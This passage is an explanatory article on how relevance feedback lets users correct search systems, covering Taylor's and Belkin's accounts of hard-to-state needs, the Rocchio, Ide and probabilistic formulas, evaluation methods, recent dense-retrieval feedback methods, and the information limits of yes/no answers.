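# How Users Communicate Intent Through Corrections in Interactive Retrieval Systems

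## What relevance feedback is and how it is studied

In relevance feedback, a person tells a search system which of its results are useful, and the system revises the search accordingly. The feedback can be as simple as marking a result as relevant or not relevant. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that builds and tests search systems, have worked on the method since the 1960s. Rocchio published early experiments in 1965, and Ide wrote a thesis on it in 1969. Both got positive results on small document collections, according to Harman's survey, *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques*.

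Suppose someone has moved into an old stone house and the inside walls are wet. They don't know the cause or the remedy, so they type *damp stone wall*. Ten results come back. The person marks two as relevant, an article on how cement render traps water in old masonry and another on lime plaster. They mark an advertisement for waterproof paint as not relevant and leave the other seven results unmarked. The system adds *lime*, *render* and *masonry* to the query because those words occur in the relevant articles. *Waterproof* and *sealant* occur in the advertisement, so they now count against a document. The next section gives the exact arithmetic, which goes back to Rocchio. The system searches again, and high in the new list is a guide to repointing masonry with lime mortar. The guide contains none of the three words the person typed, so the first query could not have found it.

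Harman treats this mismatch of words as a long-standing problem in retrieval, in which people often search with terms that most of the documents they want do not contain. Telling them to try again is not much use because, Harman points out, they have usually made their best effort in the first query and have little idea which change would help.

The *information need* is what the person wants to find, whether or not they can put it into words. A *relevance judgement* is the person's decision about whether a document meets that need, rather than whether it matches the query. The page about moss contains all three query words but doesn't help with a wet bedroom, so it isn't relevant. *Intent* is the broader word for what a person wants from any system, and in retrieval it means the information need. A *correction* is a person's response to an output that tells the system to keep or change what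 it is doing. The simplest kind is a yes or a no on a search result.

### Why people find it hard to say what they want

Relevance feedback assumes that people recognise what they want more easily than they describe it. *Relevance feedback and pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), part of a Cambridge University Press textbook, gives the usual version of this assumption, which is that a good query is hard to write if you don't know the collection, but particular documents are easy to judge. In its example, a user typed *bike* into an image search, marked four of the pictures as relevant, and got back a far more precise set without having to describe what the four had in common.

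The classic account of why describing is hard comes from a librarian. In 1968 Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on interviews of sixty to ninety minutes with special librarians and information specialists, whose job was to find material for other people. The interviews were about how librarians find out what a client wants. To explain why that is difficult, Taylor used a scheme from earlier work, with four levels of need that shade into one another:

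1. The *visceral* need is real but unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction. (The walls are wet and something is wrong.)
2. The *conscious* need is a description in the person's head, probably ambiguous and rambling.
3. The *formalized* need is a rational statement of the question. (Why do the inside walls of a stone house get wet, and what stops it?)
4. The *compromised* need is the question recast to suit what the files can deliver. (*Damp stone wall*.)

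A search system receives only the compromised need, but a skilled librarian works back from it towards the formalized need, and sometimes to the conscious one, partly by making a brief search and asking "Is this what you mean?" One of Taylor's librarians recalled a client who wanted material on "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether the client meant the spring terminals used in jacks and plugs, and the client said no, and then something about binding posts. The librarian then asked about soldered terminals, and the client said no, the wrapped type. This exchange closely resembles relevance feedback. But unlike a cross beside a search result, each no came with a few words that pointed towards the right answer, and the librarian knew enough radio engineering to use them.

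Taylor's librarians also tried to learn things that have little to do with subject matter: why the person was asking, what sort of person they were, and what kind of answer they would accept. A yes on the lime plaster article might mean that the subject is right, that the article is short and practical, or that it was free to read, but the system gets the same yes in each case. Taylor's list of what librarians try to find out comes from interviews in which they described their own work. The four levels have no such basis in the interviews, and Taylor said that no quantitative data existed on how librarians and clients negotiate a question. The levels are best read as a good account of the problem that does not quantify any part of it.

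In 1980, Nicholas Belkin extended Taylor's argument that inquirers have needs that are hard to voice. He argued that people often cannot specify what they need, even with unlimited patience, because doing so requires the knowledge they are missing. Belkin called this condition an *anomalous state of knowledge*, in which a person recognises that what they know about a topic is inadequate for the problem in front of them but usually cannot say precisely what would resolve it.

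Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, turned this into a criticism of nearly all search systems of the time, which looked for the document that most closely matched the query. That makes sense only if people can specify what they need, and if a statement of need resembles the document that would satisfy it. Belkin and his co-authors thought both assumptions were usually untenable. A document sets out what its author knows, while a query comes from what the searcher does not know. The owner of the wet house writes about damp, the symptom, but needs an article about the cause, cement render, which they have never heard of.

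The researchers thought relevance feedback only partly escapes the criticism. It demonstrably improves results and draws on the person's own judgements, which they counted as a step in the right direction, but it still works towards a final query that resembles an ideal document. They also interviewed thirty-five people about their problems, drew each person's statement as a network of associated words, and sorted the networks by structure. Ordinary matching seemed appropriate for only two of the thirty-five. However, this was a design study, and the researchers judged what was appropriate by intuition, without running the searches both ways.

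Oddy had already built a system, THOMAS, that used people's reactions to documents in place of a query. It held a network of documents, subjects and authors. It showed the person a document and used their reaction to adjust its internal picture of where in the network useful documents might lie.

People who don't yet know enough to describe what they need may not know enough to recognise it either, which is a problem for the founding assumption. On the first evening, the owner of the house might well have marked the waterproof paint "yes". Recognition is probably still easier than description, but that doesn't make it reliable. Both Taylor and Belkin also expected the need itself to change as people got more information.

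### Kinds of feedback

The marks in the damp-wall search are *explicit* feedback, meaning judgements that a person gives on purpose. *Implicit* feedback consists of judgements that the system infers from behaviour. If the person opens the render article and stays on it for four minutes, the system may infer that the article is relevant. The early web search engine DirectHit used implicit feedback, moving pages up the ranking when people chose them more often. According to *Indirect relevance feedback*, from the same textbook, this method assumes, among other things, that the summaries in a results list give a fair idea of the pages. If someone clicks on the paint advertisement because its summary promises a permanent cure, DirectHit would count the click in the page's favour even though the person had not yet read it. According to the textbook, implicit feedback is less reliable than explicit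 feedback. It is much more plentiful, though, because a busy search engine collects clicks all day, while people are often reluctant to mark anything.

In *pseudo-relevance feedback*, the system runs the query and then revises it as if the person had marked the top results relevant. *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008) reports that this mostly works, but gives an example where it would not. If the query is about copper mines and the top documents all concern mines in Chile, the revised query may move towards Chile. This movement away from what the person wants is called *query drift*. It can also happen with explicit feedback, although the person has at least had a chance to reject unwanted results.

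Feedback is *positive* when it marks an item as wanted and *negative* when it marks one as unwanted. The bicycle search used only positive feedback, and the pictures the user left unmarked had no effect on the new query. A system can also request feedback on *terms* instead of documents. It might show the owner of the house a list such as *lime, render, mortar, ventilation* and invite them to choose. Adding terms to a query is called *query expansion*. *A survey on the use of relevance feedback for information access systems* (Ruthven and Lalmas, 2003) separates automatic techniques, in which the system modifies the query (for example, by extracting *lime* from an article the user marked yes), from interactive ones, in which the person controls the change (for example, by ticking *lime* on a list).

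### Measuring whether the search improved

Almost every experiment measures *precision*, the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and *recall*, the share of relevant items that the system retrieved. Suppose the collection holds twelve documents that would help with the wet walls, and the first list of ten contains three of them, the two that the person marked and one that they skipped. Precision is 3/10, or 30%, and recall is 3/12, or 25%. If the revised list of ten contains six, precision doubles to 60% and recall to 50%.

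This improvement is overstated, for a reason that has misled a fair number of researchers. Three of the six documents were in the first list, so the person has already seen them, and the system moved them up or kept them there after being told about two of them. Harman warns that scoring of this kind generally shows "spectacular improvement", much of it unreal. The standard remedy, the *residual collection* method, removes everything the person has already seen and then compares the old and new queries on what remains. In the example, nine relevant documents remain. If the next ten results of the original query contain one of them and the first ten unseen results of the revised query contain four, feedback has raised precision from 10% to 40%. This gain is real, but residual collection scores are lower than scores calculated the ordinary way, and the two should not be compared.

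### Three kinds of evidence

These calculations depend on someone having decided which twelve documents are relevant. In a *test collection*, assessors make those decisions in advance, and researchers store them with a fixed set of documents and search topics. The best-known collections come from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of shared experiments managed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One TREC topic, reproduced in the lecture slides *Test Collections*, is petroleum exploration near the Falkland Islands, and its description excludes documents about exploration in continental South America.

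Test collections make experiments cheap and repeatable. Voorhees (2002), in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation*, credits them with more statistical power at lower cost than studies with users, because the researcher controls what varies. Researchers can test feedback with a *simulated user*, a program that looks up the assessor's stored judgement and submits it as though a person had just clicked. It can mark as many documents as the researcher likes without tiring, and by definition it is never wrong. Harman ran a similar simulation in 1988 with terms instead of documents. Choosing perfectly from the twenty best candidate terms improved results by 31% over adding terms with no selection. This result shows a designer how much there is to gain if people choose perfectly, but not how they will choose.

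The stored judgements also simplify relevance. They assume that it depends only on topic, and not on the context, the user or the time, as Arguello notes in the university course slides *Search Log Analysis*. Taylor and Belkin would have rejected all of these assumptions. The simplification has still been useful, because techniques developed on test collections have repeatedly improved working systems, as Voorhees points out in the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*.

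*Laboratory studies* use human participants, who usually search on topics that the researcher assigns. They can show what people mark, how long they take and, if the researcher asks, why. They are also hard to run well, and Kelly (2009), in *Methods for Evaluating Interactive Information Retrieval Systems with Users*, uses relevance feedback to explain why. People given the same topic are likely to type different queries. They then see different results, have different items to mark, mark different numbers of them, and get different second lists, so no two people take part in quite the same experiment.

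TREC tried to standardise this work through an Interactive Track that ran for nine years. In an early round, participants searched for documents on set topics, and the organisers scored their choices against assessors' judgements. Participants and assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant, so the scores partly measured whether a participant judged relevance as the assessors did. In a later round, nine research groups completed a common design with only six topics, and each participant's session still took about three hours. The results depended significantly on the system, the topic and the participant. When a small laboratory study with a dozen participants finds one feedback interface better than another, the difference may therefore be due to the participants rather than the interfaces.

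Another drawback of assigned topics is that participants never go through the stage at which a need is hard to put into words, which is the stage relevance feedback was supposed to help with. The Falkland topic reaches them as a finished statement, at Taylor's formalized level, with its exclusions already worked out.

*Logs* of systems in use record huge numbers of people pursuing their own needs. A search log typically holds the query, the time, the results shown, the clicks and the time spent on each page. One that AOL released in 2006 covers about 650,000 users and 20 million queries. Logs don't record why people did what they did. In an extract that Arguello reproduces, one user searched for an actor's biography and within about ten minutes clicked on the results at ranks 4, 9, 14, 21 and 24. The first four pages may have been useless, or they may all have been good and the user wanted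 more. A search session ends when the person is satisfied or gives up, and the log may not show which. Kelly therefore calls log studies mainly descriptive, though a company that changes a feature on a live system can compare what people do with and without it.

So a claim about feedback should come with its source. A 30% gain with a simulated user, a preference among twenty students and a change in click rates are different findings, even if all are described as "feedback works". They bear on how much of a person's intent a yes or a no conveys. The person with the wet walls gave three answers about ten results and could have given more. Someone who hands a long task to an AI system may correct it once, in passing, and expect it to behave differently from then on, including in situations the correction didn't cover. How far the system can safely generalise from that correction depends on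 how much of the person's intent it conveys.

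## Turning yes and no judgements into a new query

To add *lime* to a query or count *waterproof* against a document, a system must represent queries and documents in a form that it can add and subtract. The usual form is a *vector*, a list of numbers. In systems from the 1960s to the 1990s, the list had one number for each word in the vocabulary, giving that word's weight in the text. A word typically got a high weight in a document if it occurred often there and in few other documents. To score a document, the system multiplied the query's weight for each word by the document's weight for the same word and added up the products. It then listed the documents from highest score to lowest.

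### Rocchio's formula

Rocchio began with the best query that anyone could submit to such a system. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, describe it as the average of all the relevant documents' vectors minus the average of all the other documents' vectors. Nobody can write that query, because it requires knowing every relevant document before the search. After the first round of judgements, though, the system knows about a few documents, and Rocchio's formula makes do with those:

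$$\vec q_m = \alpha\,\vec q_0 \;+\; \beta\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{\vec d \in D_r}\vec d \;-\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{|D_{nr}|}\sum_{\vec d \in D_{nr}}\vec d$$

Here $\vec q_0$ is the vector of the original query and $\vec q_m$ is the vector of the modified one. $D_r$ is the set of documents the person marked relevant, $|D_r|$ is the number of documents in it, and each $\vec d$ is the vector of one document. The middle term is $\beta$ times the average vector of these documents. $D_{nr}$ is the set marked not relevant, and the last term subtracts $\gamma$ times its average vector. The designer chooses $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to set the weights of the original query, the yes judgements and the no judgements. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give 1, 0.75 and 0.15 as reasonable values.

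Suppose someone types *jaguar* and wants the animal, but half the results are about the car. With a vocabulary of only four words, the sum looks like this:

| | jaguar | car | cat | speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average wanted document | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average unwanted document | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New query | 1.6 | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.075 |

The new weight of *jaguar*, for instance, is 1 + 0.75 − 0.15 = 1.6. Under the original query, a page about the cat, like the average wanted document, and a page about the car, like the average unwanted one, both scored 1, so the system could not rank one above the other. Under the new query, the cat page scores 2.35 and the car page scores 1.41.

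The "no" judgements contributed very little to this. If the person had marked only the wanted documents, the gap between the two pages' scores would have been 0.75, and the "no" judgements widened it to 0.94. Many systems discard even that contribution because they don't allow negative weights and set *car* and *speed* to zero. The cat page then scores 2.35 and the car page 1.6, so the gap is 0.75 again, the same as with the "yes" judgements alone. In such a system, *waterproof* and *sealant* would stay out of the damp-wall query and would not lower any page's score. A "no" can still matter when a word occurs in both wanted and unwanted documents. If some of the pages about the cat also mentioned speed, the "no" judgements would reduce the weight that *speed* gained from them.

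In his own early test, Rocchio restricted new words more than the formula requires. According to Harman, a word could enter the query only if it occurred in at least half of the relevant documents and in more relevant documents than non-relevant ones. This is sensible when the system has only a few judgements, because any document contains many words unrelated to why the person liked it.

### Ide's variant and the probabilistic term weight

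Ide's variant, which the literature calls *dec-hi*, drops the averages. It adds the full vector of every document that the person marked relevant, and subtracts the vector of a single unwanted one, the unwanted document that ranked highest:

$$\vec q_{new} = \vec q_{old} + \sum_{\vec d \in D_r}\vec d \;-\; \vec d_{top}$$

With one wanted and one unwanted document, the jaguar query becomes (1, −1, 1, −0.5), so the unwanted document counts as much as the wanted one. With five wanted documents, it becomes (5, −1, 5, −0.5), and the unwanted document makes only a minor adjustment. Rocchio's formula averages the documents instead, so five similar documents move the query only as far as one does. This is a little odd, since five judgements that agree are better evidence than one. Salton and Buckley's explanation for using only one unwanted document is that it gives the query one definite point to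 move away from.

Ide compared dec-hi with two related methods, one that used all the judged documents and one that used only the relevant ones. Harman reports no major difference between the three on average, but some queries did best with positive feedback alone and others did better with some negative feedback as well. A designer who applies one rule to every query will therefore use the wrong one for some searches.

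Robertson and Sparck Jones took a different approach in 1976. They treated each word as evidence and calculated how strongly its presence indicates that a document is relevant. The version of their weight that later researchers used most goes by the name *F4*:

$$w = \log\frac{(r+0.5)\,(N-n-R+r+0.5)}{(R-r+0.5)\,(n-r+0.5)}$$

$N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $n$ of them contain the word. The person marked $R$ documents relevant, and $r$ of those contain the word. The fraction compares the odds that a relevant document contains the word with the odds that a non-relevant document does. The 0.5s keep the formula from taking the logarithm of zero when no marked document contains the word, which often happens when the person has marked only one or two. A document's score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains.

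For example, in a collection of 10,000 documents where *lime* and *waterproof* each occur in 100, both words have a weight of about 4.6 before any feedback (using natural logarithms). The person with the wet walls then marks as relevant two articles that contain *lime* but not *waterproof*. The weight of *lime* rises to 6.2, and the weight of *waterproof* falls to 3.0.

The person's "no" on the paint advertisement did not affect that calculation. F4, as normally used, counts every document not marked relevant as non-relevant, so the advertisement was already among the 9,998 others. Documents that the person rejected, skipped or never saw all have the same effect. With Rocchio's formula and dec-hi, by contrast, the seven results that the person left unmarked have no effect.

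Treating unseen documents as non-relevant does little harm in practice, because almost everything in a large collection is irrelevant to any one query. The unseen documents include the ones the person is hoping to find, but even if there were nine of these and all nine contained *lime*, taking them out of the non-relevant count would raise the word's weight by only about 0.1. The assumption is harder to defend for a small collection, or for the few documents on the screen that the person looked at and didn't mark.

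Salton and Buckley point out that F4 also ignores how heavily each word counts in a document and in the original query. To correct for this, they tried treating each of the person's own words as if it had occurred in three additional relevant documents, which keeps a couple of judgements from overwhelming the query. Reweighting a query's words can't retrieve a document that contains none of them, such as the guide to lime mortar, so the system also has to add words.

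In 1979, Sparck Jones tested how well a formula that estimates odds works with few judgements, using simulated searches in which the system was given only one or two relevant documents. Harman reports that retrieval still improved significantly over weighting the query words by their rarity alone. This is one of the more encouraging results in the early literature, because a designer can hope for about one or two judgements from a person in a hurry. However, the judgements came from a test collection, so they were all correct.

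### Which method did best

The best-known comparison of these methods is Salton and Buckley's, which tested twelve methods, half of them vector methods like Rocchio's and half probabilistic, on six collections. The collections were tiny by present standards, ranging from 1,033 biomedical documents with 30 queries to 12,684 engineering documents with 84 queries. Salton and Buckley also varied how many words the system added to the query and whether it weighted the words in each document or only recorded which ones were present, which made 72 combinations. In each run the system retrieved documents, looked up the stored judgements for the top 15, revised the query once and searched again. They removed those 15 documents before scoring, so the results cover only documents that the person would not yet have seen.

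Dec-hi did best, though it was about the simplest method in the test. When it added every word from the relevant documents, it raised precision by 87% on average across five of the collections. Rocchio's formula with weights of 0.75 for the yeses and 0.25 for the noes gained 70%, and the best of the probabilistic methods gained 69%. Rocchio's formula did worse both when it gave yeses and noes equal weight and when it ignored the noes, so the noes were useful as long as they counted for much less than the yeses.

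Salton and Buckley concluded that vector methods were generally better than probabilistic ones. Marton (2011), in *Salton and Buckley's Landmark Research in Experimental Text Information Retrieval*, suspects a bias towards vector methods and notes that the main tables leave out the results for one probabilistic variant. Harman later got substantial improvements from probabilistic feedback by running several rounds and varying how the system added words. Whether or not Marton is right, the gap between 70% and 69% is too small to support a general ranking of the two families, though dec-hi's lead is clear.

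The choice of which words to add mattered less than one might expect. Adding every word from the relevant documents beat adding only the most common ones, 87% to 76% for dec-hi, but Salton and Buckley considered the smaller set acceptable where storage or time was short. In Harman's 1988 experiments on one of the same collections, however, adding about twenty well-chosen words worked best, and adding more made the results slightly worse. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Harman added words without reweighting them, so a poor word could do more damage.

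The size of the gain varied far more between collections than between methods. These are the figures for dec-hi with all words added:

| Collection | Average words per query | Precision before | Precision after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAN | 9.2 | 0.116 | 0.301 | 160% |
| MED | 10.1 | 0.335 | 0.631 | 88% |
| CACM | 10.8 | 0.146 | 0.270 | 86% |
| INSPEC | 15.6 | 0.137 | 0.214 | 56% |
| CISI | 28.3 | 0.118 | 0.174 | 47% |

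Salton and Buckley suggested three reasons why some collections gained more than others. One is that short queries gain most, because they leave out more of what the person wants and the relevant documents can supply it. The table fits this, with the gain falling at every step as the queries get longer. The sixth collection, NPL, had the shortest queries, at 7.2 words, and gained 108% when the system ignored how often words occurred in documents, but only 46% with weighted documents.

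The table doesn't really support their further suggestion that searches that start badly have more room to improve. MED started with more than twice the precision of any other collection, yet it gained more in percentage terms than three of the other four and had the largest absolute gain.

Finally, they suggest that feedback may suit technical collections with precisely worded queries better than general collections with more rambling ones. The relevant documents for a precise query may lie close together, which makes it easier to move the query towards them. The table can't separate these explanations, because each row is a whole collection, and the collections differ in subject, document length and many other respects. The five rows fall into order by query length, which is suggestive, but they don't show how feedback affects short and long queries within the same collection.

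Marton also questions how far these findings apply to people searching interactively. Salton and Buckley say that people should treat the first query as a trial run, but their experiment began from high-quality initial searches. A person whose first query is poor may find nothing relevant in the top 15 results, and so have no terms from relevant documents to add to the query.

### Why the measured gain depends on the test

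Ruthven and Lalmas give an example in which the same feedback method scores +2.9%, −77.0%, −25.0% or +21.5% under four evaluation schemes. Someone who read only one of these figures could conclude that the method had little effect, did serious harm or worked fairly well. The scores differ because each scheme treats already-judged documents differently.

If an evaluation doesn't account for the documents a user has already marked, a system can raise its score just by putting the ones marked relevant at the top. Researchers have three established ways of avoiding this.

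*Freezing* keeps the judged documents at their original ranks and lets the revised query reorder only the documents below them. A modified form freezes the list only as far down as the last document the person marked relevant. Either way, the score can't rise just because judged documents moved up. But the frozen documents still count towards the score, and because they hold the positions that count most, they can outweigh any changes further down. With each round of feedback the system freezes more of the list, so the measured gains tend to shrink even if the query keeps getting better.

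The *residual collection* method, which Salton and Buckley used, removes the judged documents from the collection. This lowers scores, because the first search has usually already found the easiest relevant documents. The low starting score can make a percentage gain look enormous, which probably accounts for some of Salton and Buckley's 87% gain. Even useful feedback can appear to do harm if a researcher compares the revised query on the reduced collection with the original query on the full one.

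With *test and control groups*, the researcher randomly splits the collection in half. The system gets judgements on documents in one half, and the researcher runs the original and revised queries on the other. Robertson and Sparck Jones tested F4 this way. It is the cleanest test of whether the query itself has improved, because no judged document can affect the score. However, it doesn't reproduce anything a user would experience, and an uneven split can leave one half with hardly any documents relevant to a query.

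The damp-wall search shows how much the answers can differ. The original query returned three relevant documents in its first ten results and one more in the next ten. The revised query returned six in its top ten, but three of those had already been shown. Its first ten unseen results contained four relevant documents.

| How the test counts | Original query | Revised query | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
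| Top ten, old documents included | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | +100% |
| Freezing, top twenty | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | +75% |
| Residual collection for both queries | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +300% |
| Residual collection for the revised query only | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +33% |

If the revised query had found only two new documents instead of four, the bottom row would show feedback cutting precision by a third. A fair comparison, with both queries scored on the reduced collection, would still show feedback doubling precision. A large measured drop in precision in a feedback experiment may therefore mean that the revised query was bad, or only that the easy documents had been removed from the collection.

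The residual collection is probably the right choice for someone building a search system, because it reflects what users gain from giving feedback. Test and control groups come closer to showing whether a few judgements taught the system anything general about a user's intent. With either method, a percentage means little unless the reader knows how the evaluation handled the judged documents.

### Feedback in systems that use learned vectors

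Many current search systems still represent texts as vectors, but the positions no longer stand for words. A neural network converts each text into a list of several hundred numbers or more, called an *embedding*, and is trained to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Researchers call searching with these vectors *dense retrieval*. Such a system may find the guide to lime mortar from the query *damp stone wall* without any feedback, since it doesn't depend on shared words.

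Rocchio's formula, now sixty years old, also works on learned vectors without changes. Claydon, Connor and Dearle (2026), in *Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing*, restate it in its original form, in which the new query moves towards the centre of the wanted documents and away from the centre of the unwanted ones. *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (2026) tests two ways of updating a learned query vector, Rocchio's update and a simple average of the query with the feedback documents. But a designer can no longer read the result. In the jaguar example, a designer can see that *cat* gained 0.75 and *car* lost 0.15. The same update on an embedding slightly changes several hundred numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular word.

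Averaging also treats every judgement as correct, and 2025 and 2026 papers have concentrated on what to do when some are wrong. In *Embedding Surgery*, Amendola, Mallia and Perego (2026) measured the effect of wrong clicks with three simulated users of a search engine. The "perfect" user always clicked on a highly relevant document and never on an irrelevant one. The "noisy" user had an 80% chance of clicking on a highly relevant document and a 20% chance of clicking on an irrelevant one. For the "near-random" user, the chances were 60% and 40%. They tested on 43 queries from TREC and scored the top ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for putting highly relevant documents near the top. Without feedback the score was 0.674. CoRocchio, a modern descendant of Rocchio's formula that moves the query vector towards the clicked documents, raised it to 0.799 with the perfect user and 0.699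 with the noisy one. With the near-random user the score fell to 0.632, worse than with no feedback, even though that user still preferred relevant documents.

Amendola and colleagues' method changes the document vectors instead of the query. If someone clicks on the third result, the system reads the click as a preference for that document over the one directly above it. It then makes the smallest change to the two documents' vectors that puts them in the preferred order, moving the clicked document towards the query and the other away from it by an equal amount. This gained much less from the perfect user, reaching 0.702, but it reached 0.700 with the noisy user and 0.680 with the near-random one, so bad clicks never took it below the starting point. However, the comparison is uneven because CoRocchio received 1,000 simulated interactions for each query, while the document-moving method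 received 1,000 for all 43 queries together and so had far fewer chances to improve or get worse.

These scores also cover the whole list, including documents already clicked, so they mix new finds with the re-ranking that Harman warned about. A more telling test used pairs of different queries that shared a relevant passage. The researchers used assessors' judgements to correct the results for one query in each pair, then checked the results for the other. With one embedding model, the other query's results improved in 54 cases and got slightly worse in one. They didn't change in the remaining 114, mostly because the relevant passage already ranked first.

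That kind of transfer is useful when two people want the same thing. But a change to a document's vector stays in the index and affects everyone who searches afterwards, while a change to a query vector lasts only for that search. Someone who wants the animal may reject a page about the car out of preference, even though they have found no fault in the page. The method seems better suited to an editor fixing errors than to an individual saying what they want.

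Tu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval*, also address unreliable feedback. Their method, DIFF, still moves the query but trusts some items more than others. They argue that averaging wrongly treats each feedback document as a complete description of what the query should become. An article about cement render is good evidence that the query should move towards render, but no evidence that it should stay away from drainage, which might be the subject of another article the person liked.

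DIFF therefore splits each feedback vector into two parts. One part points in the same direction as the query and adds nothing new. The other is at right angles to the query, and it gives the direction $\vec u_i$ in which feedback item $i$ would change the query and the size $\ell_i$ of that change. The system then looks for the overall change $\vec\delta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

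$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\vec\delta\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \tau_i\,(\vec u_i\cdot\vec\delta - \ell_i)^2$$

The $\lambda$ term penalises any move away from the original query. The other term penalises a failure to move as far as item $i$ suggests, but only along that item's own direction. The weight $\tau_i$ is how much the system trusts that item. Suppose five documents support five unrelated changes, and the system trusts each document as much as the original query. Fitting the query to all five as complete targets would make only a sixth of each change, whereas DIFF makes half of each.

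The trust $\tau_i$ is the product of two numbers. The first is higher for an item that resembles the original query more than the other feedback items do. The second is shared by the whole set of items, and is higher when the changes they imply have similar directions and their average quality is high. If confidence in the set is low, DIFF also reduces the maximum angle the query can turn.

Tu and colleagues tested this on fourteen public collections with pseudo-relevance feedback. With one widely used embedding model and the top five results as feedback, simply combining the vectors lowered the average score from 0.549 to 0.505, while DIFF scored 0.552. The pattern was similar with two other embedding models, and with all three, DIFF scored within about 0.003 of the result without feedback. So with this kind of feedback, careful weighting mostly prevented harm and improved the score very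 little. The gains were bigger when the feedback was passages that a language model wrote in answer to the query. With the first embedding model and one style of passage, the score rose to 0.572.

No person gave any of this feedback, so it is reasonable for DIFF to place less trust in documents that look unlike the query. But if a person has marked such a document "yes", it may be precisely the article on cement render that they could not have asked for, and a system that discounted it for being different would be discarding its most useful judgement. Anyone who adapts the method to human feedback would need a different measure of reliability.

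*Robust Relevance Feedback for Interactive Known-Item Video Search* (Ma and Ngo, 2025) studies searches for one particular video, where a person has nothing to mark as relevant until they find it. The system instead shows pairs of videos, and the person picks the one closer to the target. But "closer" depends on what the person has in mind. They may be comparing the settings while the embedding mainly reflects the people in the shot, in which case an honest answer pushes the target down the list.

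Ma and Ngo's system keeps several embeddings of every video, each of which measures similarity differently. After each answer, a trained model uses the original query, the current ranking and the earlier answers to estimate which measure of similarity the person was probably using. It gives each embedding a confidence score, which the system uses to weight a Bayesian update of the probability that each video is the target. An answer that makes no sense under one embedding can still count under another, so the system doesn't have to decide whether the person was right or wrong.

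When the target began between ranks 10 and 50, the system brought it to first place in more than 60% of searches. When it began between ranks 1,000 and 5,000, the figure was still more than 40%. But the answers came from a simulated user, who always picked the video that most of the system's own embeddings placed closer to the target. No single embedding matched all of these choices. A real person may compare the videos in a way that none of the embeddings captures, and the experiment didn't test that case.

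## Choosing what to show, and how much an answer can reveal

All of these methods use a person's answers about results already on the screen. But the system also chooses which results to show, and that choice limits what it can learn. If it shows ten nearly identical articles on lime plaster, it learns little more from ten answers than from one.

### How many answers a search needs

Information theory measures how much an answer reveals in *bits*. One bit is the information in a correct answer to a yes/no question when yes and no are equally likely, and it cuts the number of possibilities in half. Halving a million possibilities 20 times leaves about one, so picking one item from a million takes about 20 bits. No system can do it reliably with fewer than 20 yes/no answers. Twenty are enough only if the person never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining items evenly.

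In a search system, each result shown acts as a yes-or-no question to the user. The user's answer to a page about lime plaster gives a full bit of information only if half of the things they might want would lead them to say yes and the other half would lead them to say no.

Suppose instead that the person wants a share $p$ of the items they see, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of their answers is wrong. They then say yes with probability $q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$, and the average answer carries

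$$I = H(q) - H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$$

$H(x)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $x$. It is 1 when $x$ is a half and falls to 0 as $x$ approaches 0 or 1. The first term is therefore how unpredictable the answer is, and the second removes the part of that unpredictability that comes from mistakes. Dividing 20 bits (more exactly, 19.93) by $I$ gives the minimum number of answers:

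| Shown items the person wants | Wrong answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 1 | 20 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.28 | 72 |
| 10% | none | 0.47 | 43 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.21 | 95 |

Errors remove more information than their frequency suggests. When one answer in ten is wrong, almost half of the information is lost, because the system can't identify which answers are wrong. Identifying the ten or so mistakes in a hundred answers would take about 47 bits, which leaves 53 of the 100 bits that error-free answers could provide.

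Unbalanced questions lose about as much information. If the person wants only one in ten of the items they see, a correct yes provides 3.3 bits, but the system usually gets a no, which provides only 0.15. If 10% of the person's answers are also wrong, half of their yeses are mistakes. Out of a hundred items, they correctly accept nine of the ten they want and wrongly accept nine of the ninety they don't.

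The table assumes that all million items are equally likely at the start, which is almost never true. Typing *damp stone wall* might rule out all but a thousand pages. Choosing among a thousand takes only 10 bits, so those three words would have given as much information as ten perfect answers, or 48 answers like those in the bottom row. The three marks that followed could add at most 3 bits, enough to cut the thousand pages to 125.

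Prior knowledge also helps when it only makes some items more likely than others. Suppose the target has an even chance of being one of sixteen popular items. If the system asks about that group first, it needs four more questions half the time and about 20 more the other half, for an average of about 13 including the first. Someone who wants an unusual item answers about 21 questions instead of 20.

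The figures in the last column also assume a single target that never changes, errors that are independent of one another, and an ideal question at every step. Allowing more than one target can make the search easier. Finding any one of a thousand acceptable pages among the million takes only about 10 bits. In real searches, errors usually aren't independent and questions usually aren't ideal, so the last column is best read as a minimum.

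### Splitting the candidates when answers may be wrong

*Generalised binary search* is the obvious way to approach that floor. At each step, the system picks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, then drops every candidate that doesn't fit the answer. Someone guessing a number by asking "higher or lower?" can always find an even split, but a search system may not be able to. If the only possible question is "is it this one?", each "no" removes a single candidate, and the search could take 999,999 questions.

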